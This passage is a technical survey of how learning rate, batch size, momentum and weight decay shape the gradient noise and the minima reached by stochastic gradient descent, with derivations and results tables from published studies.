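They also trained with small batches for up to 100 epochs before switching to large batches. Switching in the first few epochs still led to a sharp region, with no gain in accuracy. Switching later gave flatter and more accurate solutions, so the noise seems to matter most before the network settles in a region.

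The learning rate stayed the same when the batch size increased, so η/B became about 20 times smaller on CIFAR-10. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the batch size or the ratio caused the difference.

### One ratio at two learning rates

In *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD* (2017), Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues trained VGG-11, an 11-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 with η = 0.001 and B = 128, and again with both values five times as large (0.005 and 640). The learning curves nearly coincided when plotted against epochs. The diffusion approximation predicts this, because one step at the larger learning rate advances training as far as five at the smaller one, and an epoch has a fifth as many steps at the larger batch size.

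The curves were also similar when the ratio η/B changed during training. In one run the batch size oscillated between 128 and 640 at a fixed learning rate of 0.005, and in another the learning rate oscillated between 0.001 and 0.005 at a fixed batch size of 128. Both runs covered the same range of η/B, but their learning rates differed by a factor of five whenever the noise was low.

They then increased the batch size from 50 for VGG-11 and ResNet-56 (a 56-layer network with shortcut connections between layers). Raising the learning rate in proportion to the batch size reproduced the small-batch curve fairly closely, while raising it in proportion to the square root of the batch size left larger gaps.

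To see whether varying the noise helps, they compared cyclic schedules with a constant learning rate on VGG-11. They tuned the learning rate and cycle length on validation data, and the highest value in each cycle was five times the lowest:

| Schedule | Sharpness | Training loss | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate jumps between two values | 11.0 | 0.054 | 90.2% |
| Batch size jumps between two values | 9.0 | 0.057 | 90.2% |
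| Learning rate rises and falls gradually | 9.8 | 0.067 | 89.9% |
| Constant | 19.5 | 0.056 | 88.2% |

Cycling the batch size worked as well as cycling the learning rate, so the benefit comes from changing the noise level and does not require changing the step length.

Jastrzębski and colleagues trained four-layer networks on Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small images of clothing, with learning rates from 0.005 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 25 to 1,000. They trained each network for 300 epochs and kept those that fitted about 100 per cent of the training data. A higher ratio of learning rate to batch size (η/B) correlated with lower sharpness and better validation accuracy, and runs with the same ratio had similar accuracy. On MNIST with a quarter or half of the training labels randomised, a higher ratio also gave better accuracy on clean data after the network had memorised the wrong labels.

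The ratio rule failed when η and B were both scaled up too far. When both were multiplied by the same factor, starting from η = 0.1 and B = 50, the curves separated once the factor was large, and they separated at a smaller factor when the training set was smaller. Both effects were expected, because large steps make the diffusion approximation inaccurate and a batch that is a sizeable part of the data set has less noise than C/B.

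### Loss and curvature at the end of training

Jastrzębski and colleagues explain the link between the ratio and flatness with a formula for the average loss near the end of training. They assume that the loss there is a quadratic bowl with a minimum of zero, and that the gradient noise covariance C equals the Hessian H. The spread is then η/(2B) in every direction, and the average loss is

E(L) = (η/4B) · Tr H

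If two runs end with the same average loss and one has five times the ratio η/B, the formula implies that its Hessian has a fifth of the other's trace. The formula relates these three quantities at the end of training and does not explain how SGD found a flat region.

The two assumptions are hard to satisfy together. The derivation needs C to be positive in every direction. But the loss on a single example cannot be negative, so if the minimum loss is zero, every example has zero loss there (interpolation) and C is zero. At best, the formula is an approximation for a network that has nearly fit the data.

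The assumption C = H is also unnecessary. Taking the trace of the equation ΣH + HΣ = (η/B)C gives 2Tr(HΣ) = (η/B)Tr C, and the average loss is half of Tr(HΣ). Therefore

E(L) = (η/4B) · Tr C

Luo and Wang (2020), in *How Many Factors Influence Minima in SGD?*, tested whether Tr H can stand in for Tr C. They trained ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10 for 125 epochs, cut the learning rate tenfold at epochs 60 and 100, and averaged five runs per setting. The table is in order of the initial η/B:

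| Initial η/B | η | B | Tr H (millions) | Tr C (millions) | Tr H / Tr C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5 | 100 | 45.6 | 4.6 | 9.9 |
| 0.0025 | 0.5 | 200 | 41.1 | 3.5 | 11.8 |
| 0.002 | 0.2 | 100 | 44.4 | 5.5 | 8.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 | 200 | 33.9 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 500 | 54.2 | 5.4 | 10.1 |
| 0.0008 | 0.08 | 100 | 22.4 | 9.5 | 2.4 |
| 0.0004 | 0.08 | 200 | 31.9 | 10.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.0004 | 0.2 | 500 | 35.3 | 4.3 | 8.3 |
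| 0.00016 | 0.08 | 500 | 63.3 | 9.5 | 6.6 |

The trace of H was 2.4 to 11.8 times the trace of C, so the formula with Tr H can overstate the average loss by an order of magnitude. The trace of H also did not fall steadily as the ratio of learning rate to batch size rose, as it would if a higher ratio always led to flatter minima. It differed by 60 per cent between the two settings with a ratio of 0.001.

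Luo and Wang conclude that the formula with Tr C is right. Their evidence for it is weaker than their evidence against C = H, because it consists mainly of learning curves that coincide when η/B is equal, which both formulas predict.

Every one of these formulas also assumes that the weights have reached a stationary distribution. In 2018 Sho Yaida derived relations that make it possible to check this during training. An SGD step changes the squared length of the weight vector by −2ηθ·g + η²‖g‖², where g is the mini-batch gradient. In a stationary distribution this change averages zero, and therefore

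E[θ·∇L] = (η/2) · E‖g‖²

The relation holds for any learning rate and any shape of loss, provided the averages are finite. In the one-weight bowl it becomes hΣ = (η/2)(h²Σ + σ²/B), a rearrangement of the exact formula for the spread. In a bowl with many weights and a minimum loss of zero, θ·∇L equals 2L, so the average loss is exactly (η/4)E‖g‖². This is the Tr C formula plus a term for the full gradient, and that term matters when steps are large.

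Requiring the average loss to stay constant gives a second relation, E‖∇L‖² ≈ (η/2)·E[gᵀHg], which is exact for a quadratic loss and approximate otherwise. Yaida tracked running averages of both sides of the first relation while training small image classifiers, and cut the learning rate when they agreed. Agreement is necessary for stationarity but doesn't prove it, since the weights can drift slowly while the two averages stay close. Without a penalty on the weights, some networks never settle, because a classifier that already labels every training image correctly can keep lowering its loss by making its weights larger.

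### Linear scaling on ImageNet

In *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017) tested the linear scaling rule, which multiplies the learning rate by k when the batch size grows by a factor of k. They trained ResNet-50 for 90 epochs on ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. They set the learning rate to η = 0.1 · B/256 for batch size B and divided it by 10 at epochs 30, 60 and 80.

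Goyal and colleagues justify the linear scaling rule by comparing k small steps with one large step. Over k small steps, SGD adds up k mini-batch gradients. If the weights move so little that these gradients barely change, one step with the combined batch and k times the rate ends in almost the same place. This argument does not involve a stationary distribution. It breaks down early in training, when gradients change quickly, so they used gradual warmup, raising the rate in equal increments over the first five epochs.

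| B | η | Warmup | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | gradual | 23.74% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 | five epochs at 0.1, then a jump | 25.88% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | none | 41.67% |

With the linear rule and gradual warmup, the large-batch error was within 0.14 points of the small-batch error, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 across five runs. Training took one hour on 256 processors instead of 29 hours on eight. The training curves also matched, so Goyal and colleagues attribute the usual trouble with large batches to optimisation rather than poorer generalisation, at least on ImageNet.

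The error stayed stable for batches from 64 to 8,192 images and rose beyond that. Training diverged above 65,536. *ImageNet Training in Minutes* (2017) found the same batch-size limit of 8,192 for ResNet-50, but only 1,024 for AlexNet, an older network. The stability limit on sharpness is one likely reason for these batch-size limits. With ordinary momentum of 0.9, full-batch descent is stable only where the sharpness is below 3.8/η. This threshold is 38 at the small-batch rate of 0.1, 1.2 at a rate of 3.2, and 0.15 at the rate of 25.6 that the linear rule assigns to a batch of 65,536. Warmup may help because it gives the weights time to reach a region flat enough for the full rate.

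In many batch-size experiments, η/B sets the amount of training as well as the noise, because the number of epochs is fixed. Over E epochs, SGD takes EN/B steps, so its learning rates add up to EN · η/B. In the last row of the table, where B = 8,192 and η = 0.1, this total is a thirty-second of the baseline's, and much of the 41.67 per cent error may come from the network's weights not having moved far enough.

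*Train longer, generalize better* (2017) attributes the accuracy gap mainly to the number of updates, and notes that small-batch runs end farther from their starting weights than large-batch runs. According to the survey *Large-Scale Deep Learning Optimizations* (2021), the gap can disappear completely when large-batch runs get enough updates. Keskar and colleagues trained until the loss stopped improving, but a flat training loss does not show that the weights of the two runs have moved equally far.

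The same confound affects the Fashion-MNIST grid. All runs lasted 300 epochs, so those with a higher η/B also trained more in this sense. A network's loss and curvature can both keep shrinking as it grows more confident about images it already classifies correctly, which would make high-ratio runs look flatter even if noise had no effect.

### Growing the batch instead of cutting the rate

If the noise depends on η/B, a developer can reduce it by raising B, without touching η. Smith and Le (2017), in *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent*, derived a measure of the noise that covers this case:

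g = η(N/B − 1) ≈ ηN/B

The −1 is the correction for drawing batches without replacement. With momentum m, the approximate noise scale becomes ηN/(B(1 − m)).

They then looked for a noise scale that gives the best test accuracy. They trained a network with one hidden layer of 800 units on 1,000 MNIST images, for 10,000 steps at η = 1 and m = 0.9. The network could not train with batches below about 10, and test accuracy peaked at an intermediate batch size. As expected from the noise scale, the best batch size grew in proportion to the learning rate over two orders of magnitude, and in proportion to 1/(1 − m) when they varied the momentum. Above about 20,000 training images, the best batch size also grew in proportion to the number of images, N.

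The ratio rule alone does not explain the dependence on the data set size N, because the spread in a bowl depends on η/B and not on N. Smith and Le explain the optimum by analogy with Bayesian inference, in which the posterior narrows as the data set grows, so the amount of noise needed to match it also shrinks. Mandt and colleagues' best learning rate for sampling from a posterior has the same form, with η/B proportional to 1/N.

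In *Don't Decay the Learning Rate, Increase the Batch Size*, Smith, Kindermans and colleagues (2017) applied the noise scale to training schedules. They trained a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 with three schedules. The first cut the learning rate fivefold at set epochs, the second multiplied the batch size by five at the same epochs, and the third increased the batch size once and then cut the learning rate. Plotted against epochs, the three training curves were almost identical, whether the optimizer was plain SGD, SGD with either of two kinds of momentum, or Adam.

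Growing the batch reduces the number of updates, and starting with a larger rate and batch reduces it further. In each of the following schedules, the initial noise scale is about 390 and falls fivefold three times:

| Schedule | Initial η | Initial B | Momentum | Updates | Median test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut the learning rate | 0.1 | 128 | 0.9 | about 80,000 | 94.3% |
| Grow the batch | 0.1 | 128 | 0.9 | about 29,000 | 94.2% |
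| Higher initial rate, grow the batch | 0.5 | 640 | 0.9 | under 6,500 | 94.2% |
| Higher momentum as well | 0.5 | 3,200 | 0.98 | under 2,500 | 93.5% |

The experiments capped the batch size at 5,120 images, a tenth of the training set, and then reduced the learning rate instead. Higher momentum lowered accuracy by almost a percentage point even though the noise scale was the same. Momentum carries old gradients forward for about B/(N(1 − m)) epochs, where B is the batch size, N is the training set size and m is the momentum coefficient. This is 0.03 epochs in the first schedule and more than three in the last, so updates in the last schedule respond more slowly to changes in the loss.

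Smith and colleagues trained a larger network, Inception-ResNet-V2, on ImageNet with an initial batch size of 8,192. They lowered the noise three times, first by increasing the batch size to 81,920 and then twice by cutting the learning rate. This reduced the number of updates from about 14,000 to below 6,000. Two runs reached 78.1 and 76.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 78.7 and 77.8 per cent when only the learning rate changed. Smith and colleagues say the difference is similar to the variation between runs, and it is hard to conclude more from two runs of each schedule.

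*Increasing Both Batch Size and Learning Rate Accelerates Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2024) proves a convergence rate of 1/√T after T steps when the batch grows polynomially or exponentially, even with a constant learning rate. With a fixed batch and a constant rate, the noise floor prevents this. However, the bound is in terms of steps, not examples, and a batch that doubles at regular intervals soon becomes huge.

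Language-model developers still mainly change the learning rate, as in the warmup–stable–decay schedule in the *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report*. They mostly use variants of Adam, for which the linear rule is wrong.

### The square-root rule for Adam

Malladi, Lyu and colleagues (2022) derived the scaling rule for Adam and for RMSProp, a simpler related optimizer, in *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms*. Both optimizers divide each weight's gradient by the square root of a running average of its recent squares. When noise dominates the gradient, this square root is close to the standard deviation s of the mini-batch noise, which is proportional to 1/√B for batch size B. Each step is then about η/s times the gradient, where η is the learning rate.

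Suppose the average gradient ḡ stays constant for t steps. The weight moves by tηḡ/s on average, and its variance grows to tη². To keep both the same when the batch size B changes, tη/s and tη² must stay fixed, so η must be proportional to 1/s, and hence to √B, while t is proportional to 1/B. If the batch is four times as large, the learning rate doubles and the number of steps falls to a quarter, so the number of epochs stays the same.

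For plain SGD, the average movement is tηḡ and the variance is tη²s², and the same reasoning gives the linear rule. Adam divides by s, which already makes its steps larger when the batch grows, so its learning rate needs a smaller increase. Its running averages also have to discount old gradients faster, because each step covers more examples. For a batch k times as large, 1 − β becomes k(1 − β), where β is the fraction of an average that Adam keeps at each step.

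Malladi and colleagues proved that their stochastic differential equations approximate the two algorithms and that the square-root rule leaves the equations unchanged. In their experiments on image and language models, the square-root rule matched small-batch training more closely than the linear rule did. The argument requires noise to dominate the average gradient. They show that no such approximation exists when the noise is much smaller than the average gradient, as it can be with very large batches.

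The square-root rule conflicts with some of the evidence for growing the batch instead of cutting the learning rate. Under this rule, Adam's noise depends on η/√B, so the batch would have to grow 25-fold to replace a fivefold cut. Smith and colleagues grew it only fivefold, and their Adam curves still closely matched those from cutting the learning rate. The noise may not have dominated in their runs, or CIFAR-10 accuracy may be too insensitive to distinguish the square-root rule from a linear one.

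### Which of several minima the noise favours

The argument that a higher η/B leads to wide minima is simplest when the noise has the same variance σ² in every direction and at every position. The diffusion approximation is then

dθ = −η∇L dt + (ησ/√B) dW

Let p(θ) be the stationary density. The pull of the gradient carries probability downhill at a rate of η∇L·p, while the noise spreads it from dense to sparse regions at a rate of (η²σ²/2B)∇p. In the stationary distribution these two flows cancel:

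η∇L · p + (η²σ²/2B) ∇p = 0

Dividing by p gives ∇log p = −(2B/(ησ²))∇L, and so

p(θ) ∝ exp(−2B·L(θ)/(ησ²))

For the one-weight bowl this is a Gaussian with variance ησ²/(2Bh), the small-step spread. Jastrzębski and colleagues give exp(−L/(2T)) with T = ησ²/B, which does not follow from their stochastic differential equation and would make the variance four times as large. Correcting the constant does not change their qualitative argument.

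To compare two minima, approximate the loss around each by a bowl and integrate the density. If their losses are L₁ and L₂ and their Hessians are H₁ and H₂, the ratio of their probabilities is

p₁/p₂ = √(det H₂/det H₁) · exp(2B(L₂ − L₁)/(ησ²))

The square root makes a wider minimum more probable, and the exponential makes a deeper one more probable. In an example with a single weight, σ² = 1 and η = 0.1, the wide minimum has curvature 0.01, and the narrow one has curvature 1 but a loss 0.001 lower. With B = 32, the wide minimum is about five times as probable as the narrow one. With B = 320, the narrow one is about 60 times as probable.

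Width can matter much more in a network. If the curvature along each of 1,000 directions is 1 per cent lower in one minimum than in the other, the square root alone favours the flatter minimum by a factor of about 152.

These probabilities describe SGD after an extremely long run. Leaving a minimum over a barrier of height b takes on the order of exp(2Bb/(ησ²)) steps, ignoring slower-varying factors. With the numbers above and a barrier of 0.05, this is about 80 trillion steps at B = 32. Jastrzębski and colleagues acknowledge that their result needs exponentially long times. A real run may therefore stay in the region that it reached early, as the experiments of Keskar and colleagues with late switches to large batches suggest. (Minima that form a connected valley are different, because the weights can drift along the valley without crossing a barrier.)

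The assumption of uniform noise is also unrealistic for networks. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues drop it in *What is the Long-Run Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent?* (2024) and study the discrete steps directly, using large deviations theory, which estimates the probability of rare events. SGD moves uphill only when a sequence of noisy gradients happens to point the wrong way. They give each path a penalty that increases as the path departs further from steady descent and as the noise along it gets weaker. The lowest-penalty ways of reaching minimum i from all the others determine its energy Eᵢ, and as η becomes small, the probability of finding the weights near that minimum behaves like exp(−Eᵢ/η).

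They prove that, for small steps, SGD spends nearly all its time near the minima with the lowest energy, which need not have the lowest loss. For uniform Gaussian noise, the energy of a minimum is 2L/σ², where σ² is the variance of the gradient noise in one step. Replacing this variance by σ²/B recovers the exponent derived above. The width of a minimum doesn't affect its energy, only the factor in front of the exponential, which matters less as η shrinks. So under uniform noise, wide minima have an advantage only at a finite η/B, and in the limit SGD spends nearly all its time near the deepest minimum.

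Noise that changes with position can reverse this. Suppose two equally deep minima in one dimension are separated by a barrier of 0.05, and the noise variance is 4 on the left side and 1 on the right. Twice the barrier height divided by the noise variance is then 0.025 for the left minimum and 0.1 for the right. Multiplying the difference of 0.075 by B/η = 320 gives 24, so the right minimum is about e²⁴ times as probable as the left. The left minimum would have to be four times as deep for the two to be about equally probable.

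Azizian and colleagues apply this to a noise model in which the variance grows with both the loss and the curvature, as earlier experiments on deep networks suggest. Their lower bound on the energy of all the other minima grows as the chosen minimum becomes flatter, but depends only logarithmically on its depth. This supports the preference for flat minima better than a uniform-noise model does. Their theorems require noise that never vanishes, which excludes networks that fit every example exactly, and don't give the number of steps needed to approach the long-run distribution.

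### Where the diffusion approximation fails

All these arguments about networks assume small steps, yet the learning rates in successful training are often large. Li, Malladi and Arora (2021), in *On the Validity of Modeling SGD with Stochastic Differential Equations (SDEs)*, found a way to test the assumption. Simulating the stochastic differential equation directly would require the full gradient and the noise covariance at many tiny steps. Instead, they draw two batches and combine their losses with weights

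(1 + √(2l − 1))/2 and (1 − √(2l − 1))/2

These weights sum to 1, so the average gradient is unchanged, and their squares sum to l, so the noise covariance is l times as large. Dividing the learning rate by l and taking l times as many steps does not change the differential equation. With l = 1 the method is ordinary SGD, and as l grows it converges to the diffusion approximation. If the training curves stay the same for all l, the approximation describes SGD well in that setting.

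The test used a 32-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10 for 300 epochs. At B = 128 and η = 0.8, the curves for l from 1 to 32 agreed with SGD. At B = 1,024 and η = 6.4, the curves with larger l converged to one another but not to SGD. The linear scaling rule also failed at that batch size.

The failure at large batches has a simple cause. Let G be the squared length of the full gradient and V the total variance of the noise at batch size B. A step has an average squared length of η²(G + V). If the batch and the learning rate both grow by a factor of k, the noise variance falls to V/k, the squared rate grows to k²η² and the number of steps falls to a kth. The squared step lengths over an epoch then add up in proportion to

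η²(V + kG)

The noise contribution stays constant under linear scaling, but the gradient contribution grows with k, so the rule works while kG is small compared with V.

For networks with normalisation layers and a penalty on the weights, Li and colleagues proved that the linear rule must fail when k exceeds c²(1 + V/G). Here c, which they set to √2, is the largest factor by which the compared quantities may differ between the two runs. A developer can predict the largest workable batch by measuring V and G in one small-batch run after it reaches a steady state. If V/G were 9 at a batch of 100, for example, the rule would have to fail above 2,000. In Li and colleagues' experiments on three networks, test error began to rise close to the predicted batch size.

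The diffusion approximation implies linear scaling, but linear scaling can also hold without it. If each example's gradient does not depend on the weights, one step with k times the learning rate and batch size makes exactly the same update as k small steps on the same examples, even if the noise is far from Gaussian.

Li and colleagues also trained a CIFAR-10 network with the full gradient plus Gaussian noise of the same covariance as the mini-batch noise. It reached 89.3 per cent test accuracy, compared with 89.4 per cent for SGD with batches of 125. The same schedule without noise gave 75.5 per cent. In this experiment, accuracy depended heavily on the covariance of the noise but hardly at all on the rest of its distribution, so heavy-tailed gradient noise is an unlikely explanation for SGD's accuracy.

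### Tuning, full batches and the value of flatness

The 75.5 per cent figure comes from a schedule designed for SGD, and large batches may do better with settings tuned for them. In a large 2019 study, Christopher Shallue and colleagues tuned the learning rate and other settings separately for each task and batch size, then counted the steps needed to reach a target error on held-out data. At first, doubling the batch size halved the number of steps, but the savings then shrank until a larger batch saved no steps. That point varied greatly between tasks, and no single rule for scaling the learning rate worked everywhere. They found no evidence that large batches make a network generalise worse when it has enough tuning and steps.

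In 2021 Jonas Geiping and colleagues trained modern networks on CIFAR-10 with full-batch gradients, which have no sampling noise, and matched the accuracy of well-tuned SGD. They had to train for much longer, limit the size of the gradient and add an explicit penalty on that size. The penalty imitates an effect that theory attributes to small-batch SGD, so the result shows that the noise can be replaced, though it may still matter in ordinary training.

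Researchers also dispute whether flatness itself makes networks generalise better. Laurent Dinh and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that a network with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged, makes the same predictions if the weights entering a unit are divided by 10 and those leaving it are multiplied by 10. The curvature with respect to each incoming weight becomes 100 times as large, so a sharp minimum can generalise exactly as well as a flat one.

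Jastrzębski and colleagues reply that such minima exist but SGD does not seek them out. Smith and Le have a different answer, based on the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability that a model assigns to the training labels after averaging over all its weights. Near a minimum, the negative logarithm of the evidence is approximately

N·L + ½ Σᵢ ln(λᵢ/λ)

where L includes the penalty on the weights, λᵢ are the curvatures of the summed loss and λ is the strength of the penalty. Rescaling the weights changes λᵢ, but keeping the model the same requires a matching change in λ, and the two cancel. The measure therefore penalises sharp minima without depending on the choice of units. In a logistic regression on 800 MNIST images, it followed the test loss closely for both correct and random labels. Smith and Le could not compute it for deep networks, and their batch-size experiments used no penalty,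 so the evidence doesn't directly explain them.

Several results suggest that flatness is at most part of the explanation. Keskar and colleagues found that data augmentation and two other remedies narrowed the accuracy gap between large-batch and small-batch training, but the large-batch solutions stayed relatively sharp. Smith and Le found that a quadratic penalty on the weights shrank the gap considerably. With the penalty, full-batch training had slightly lower test accuracy than small-batch training without it, but also a lower test loss.

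## Networks with normalisation layers and weight decay

The residual networks in the ImageNet and CIFAR-10 experiments contain normalisation layers, and developers usually train such networks with weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step. With this combination, the weights grow or shrink until they offset part of any change in the learning rate η, so the spread that affects the network's predictions scales with the square root of η/B.

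### Why only the direction matters

A unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs, wᵀx. Batch normalisation, which Ioffe and Szegedy introduced in 2015, subtracts the mean of this sum over the mini-batch and divides by its standard deviation. If every weight in w doubles, the sum, the mean and the standard deviation all double, so the output stays the same. Layer normalisation uses the mean and standard deviation over all the units of a layer for one example, so its output stays the same if all the layer's weights double. The loss is therefore scale-invariant, meaning it depends on the direction of w but not on its length r.

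Changing the length of w leaves the loss unchanged, so the gradient is perpendicular to w. The gradient also shrinks as 1/r, where r is the length of w, because a step of a given size turns a longer vector through a smaller angle. Li, Lyu and Arora (2020), in *Reconciling Modern Deep Learning with Traditional Optimization Analyses*, use the toy loss x²/(x² + y²). At (0.6, 0.8), where r = 1, the loss is 0.36 and the gradient has length 0.96. At (1.2, 1.6), where r = 2, the loss is still 0.36, but the gradient has length 0.48. The curvature shrinks faster, as 1/r².

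An SGD step moves w by η times a gradient that carries a factor of 1/r. The change in direction is this movement divided by r, which brings in another 1/r. The direction therefore moves as if w had length 1 and the learning rate were

η_eff = η/r²

This is the effective learning rate. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, worked out what this implies for weight decay. A penalty on large weights normally limits which functions a model can represent, but a normalised network can shrink its weights without changing its predictions. Weight decay therefore affects training only through r, and smaller weights mean a higher effective rate.

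Without weight decay, the weights can only grow. Each step is perpendicular to w, so by Pythagoras it adds η²G/r² to r², where G is now the mean squared length of the mini-batch gradient at r = 1, not of the full gradient alone as in the previous section. If G stays constant, r² eventually grows as η√(2Gt) and the effective rate falls as 1/√(2Gt) for any η. *Three Mechanisms of Weight Decay Regularization* (2018) measured the effective rate in the first layer of a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-100. The rate fell tenfold over the first 50 epochs without weight decay, but stayed roughly constant within each stage of the schedule with it. The paper concludes that this difference explains nearly all of the improvement in generalisation that weight decay brings to networks with batch normalisation.

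### The balance of lengths

Weight decay multiplies w by 1 − ηλ at each step, where λ is now the decay coefficient and not a curvature. For small ηλ this removes 2ηλr² from r². Growth and decay balance when η²G/r² = 2ηλr², which gives

r⁴ = ηG/(2λ) and η_eff = √(2ηλ/G)

With η = 0.1, λ = 0.0005 and G = 1, r⁴ is 100, so the weight norm r is about 3.16 and the effective learning rate η/r² is 0.01. At this norm, the gradient adds 0.001 to r² at each step and weight decay removes the same amount.

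Van Laarhoven's paper gives the same fourth-root law for r but writes the effective rate as √(η/λ), which does not follow from the law. His experiments support √(ηλ), since the best learning rate for a small CIFAR-10 network was inversely proportional to λ.

The angle through which w turns in one step is η√G/r². In balance, G cancels and the angle equals √(2ηλ), so it depends only on η and λ, which the developer chooses. In the example it is 0.01 radians, or 0.6 degrees. Wan, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Spherical Motion Dynamics*, point out that a network in balance keeps turning by the same angle at every step, which undermines an earlier explanation that r settles because training has converged. They proved that r settles if G stays roughly constant while the balance forms, which can happen long before training ends. Their measurements on ImageNet and on the object-detection data set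 MS COCO agreed well with the predicted lengths and angles.

For small ηλ, r⁴ changes by 2η²G − 4ηλr⁴ per step, so its distance from the balanced value shrinks by a factor of e every 1/(4ηλ) steps. In the example this is 5,000 steps, or about 13 epochs on CIFAR-10 with B = 128. Momentum replaces η by η/(1 − m) in both the balanced r⁴ and the number of steps. With m = 0.9, the balanced r⁴ is ten times as large, and r⁴ approaches it in a tenth of the steps.

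### What happens to the ratio rule

If noise dominates the mini-batch gradient, G equals S/B, where S is the total variance of a single example's gradient at r = 1. The effective rate is then √(2ηλB/S). By the small-step formula, the spread of the direction is proportional to η_eff/B, so

spread of the direction ∝ √(ηλ/B)

The spread of the weights still follows the ratio rule. Along one axis it is ησ²/(2Bh), and the factors of 1/r² in the noise variance σ² and the curvature h cancel. But the predictions depend on this spread divided by r², and r² grows as √(η/(λB)), so the spread of the weights' direction is proportional to √(ηλ/B). Learning rate and batch size still enter only through η/B, as linear scaling requires, but quadrupling this ratio only doubles the spread of the direction. Changing the weight decay λ has the same effect on this spread as changing the learning rate by the same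 factor.

These relations hold only once the lengths are in balance. Starting from the example above, the table shows the spread of the direction as a multiple of its old value, before and after r adjusts:

| Change | Before r adjusts | After r adjusts | Steps for r to adjust, 1/(4ηλ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut η tenfold | 0.1 | 0.32 | 50,000 |
| Grow B tenfold | 0.1 | 0.32 | 5,000 |
| Cut λ tenfold | 1 | 0.32 | 50,000 |

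Cutting the learning rate tenfold and growing the batch tenfold have the same effect after the same number of examples. Either change lowers the noise tenfold at first, but the noise then rises partway back as the weights shrink. A lasting tenfold reduction would need a hundredfold cut in η.

Li, Lyu and Arora use these changes in the effective rate to explain why the error drops sharply after a learning rate cut and then creeps up again. Developers usually stop training soon after the last cut, when accuracy is best. In the example, the effective rate falls from 0.01 to 0.001 at the cut and has recovered only to 0.00115 after 40 more epochs, so most of its rise comes after such a run has ended.

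The dependence on B is less certain than the dependence on η and λ. With batch normalisation, the mean and standard deviation also vary from batch to batch, so the noise covariance need not be proportional to 1/B, especially for small batches. Li, Lyu and Arora therefore kept B fixed in their theory. For large batches, the full gradient also matters because it adds a part to G that does not shrink as B grows. Multiplying η and B by the same factor then lengthens the weights instead of leaving r unchanged. In their 2021 work on the diffusion approximation, Li and colleagues derived their limit on linear scaling by requiring three quantities, including the squared length of the weights, to roughly agree between two runs.

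### The intrinsic learning rate

The effect of η and λ can be separated from the effect of the noise by a change of variable. Write w = √η·v. The gradient at w is the gradient at v divided by √η, so an SGD step with weight decay becomes

vₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ)vₜ − g(vₜ)

where g is the mini-batch gradient. The learning rate now appears only in the product ηλ and in the starting length of v, whose influence fades as the balance forms. Li, Lyu and Arora call ηλ the intrinsic learning rate. The argument is exact for plain SGD if the loss is fully scale-invariant, and it needs neither small steps nor Gaussian noise.

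Suppose one run uses η = 0.1 and λ = 0.0005 and another uses η = 0.01 and λ = 0.005. If they see the same batches and the first starts from the second's initial weights multiplied by √10, they make identical predictions at every step. With G = 1, the weight lengths settle at 3.16 and 1, so the curvature with respect to the weights is ten times as large in the second run. Comparing the sharpness of normalised networks trained with different values of η/λ can therefore mislead in the same way as comparing the sharpness of Dinh's rescaled ReLU networks.

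To test whether ηλ determines where training settles, Li, Lyu and Arora trained a four-layer convolutional network on MNIST 500 times under each of three schedules. One kept η and λ at 0.1. The others started with either η or λ four times as large and halved it after epochs 40 and 80, so ηλ was the same in all three from epoch 81. From then on, the average training and test errors matched across schedules, even after every run switched to η = 0.01 without weight decay. The distribution of predicted classes for each test image also appeared to be the same, since the measured difference between schedules kept shrinking as the number of runs grew. This is an easy case, because with ηλ = 0.01 the lengths of the weight vectors settle within about 25 steps.

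They repeated the test on CIFAR-10 with a 32-layer residual network, plain SGD and B = 128. Five schedules differed for 500 epochs and then used the same η and λ for another 500. The accuracies and lengths became similar, and every run reached about 95 per cent test accuracy after a final cut in the learning rate with no weight decay.

Another experiment measured how long settling takes. VGG-16 networks were trained until they settled at several values of ηλ, then η was divided by 10 and λ multiplied by 10. This change leaves the balanced effective rate the same but cuts the current one to a tenth of that value. The number of steps the networks took to return to the balanced rate was nearly proportional to 1/(ηλ), as the formula for r⁴ predicts.

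If only the final ηλ matters, a large initial learning rate should save time without improving the result. Li, Lyu and Arora found that momentum SGD starting at η = 0.001 matched the test accuracy of the standard schedule starting at 0.1, but it trained for 5,000 epochs before the final learning-rate cut. Networks that settled at a smaller ηλ before that cut were more accurate after it, so longer training can improve the result.

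Li, Lyu and Arora found that the weights in these networks did not settle around one minimum. In a bowl, the average distance between two positions in a run levels off as the time between them grows. Here it kept growing and reached about 39, roughly the length of the weight vector itself, which means the two weight vectors pointed in directions about 60 degrees apart. The distribution of the network's outputs did settle. They conjecture that this takes on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps, although the general bounds for weights grow exponentially with 1/η. The conjecture is unproven, and it fails for some starting points, such as a network in which every unit is inactive. The time scale is natural, though, because where the loss is flat, only weight decay erases old values, and a fraction (1 − ηλ)ˢ of them remains after s steps.

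### The comparison with an ideal gas

Sadrtdinov, Lobacheva and colleagues (2025), in *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics*, assume that the mini-batch gradient noise at r = 1 has the same variance σ² in all d − 1 directions perpendicular to w, where d is the number of weights. The stationary density of the direction is then proportional to exp(−L/T), as for any uniform noise, with

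T = η_eff σ²/2 = √(ηλσ²/(2(d − 1)))

An ideal gas obeys pV = RT, where p is the pressure, V the volume, T the temperature and R a constant. The balance of lengths has this form if p is the weight decay λ, V is r²/2 and R is (d − 1)/2. Stronger decay shrinks the weights, as higher pressure compresses a gas, and stronger noise enlarges them.

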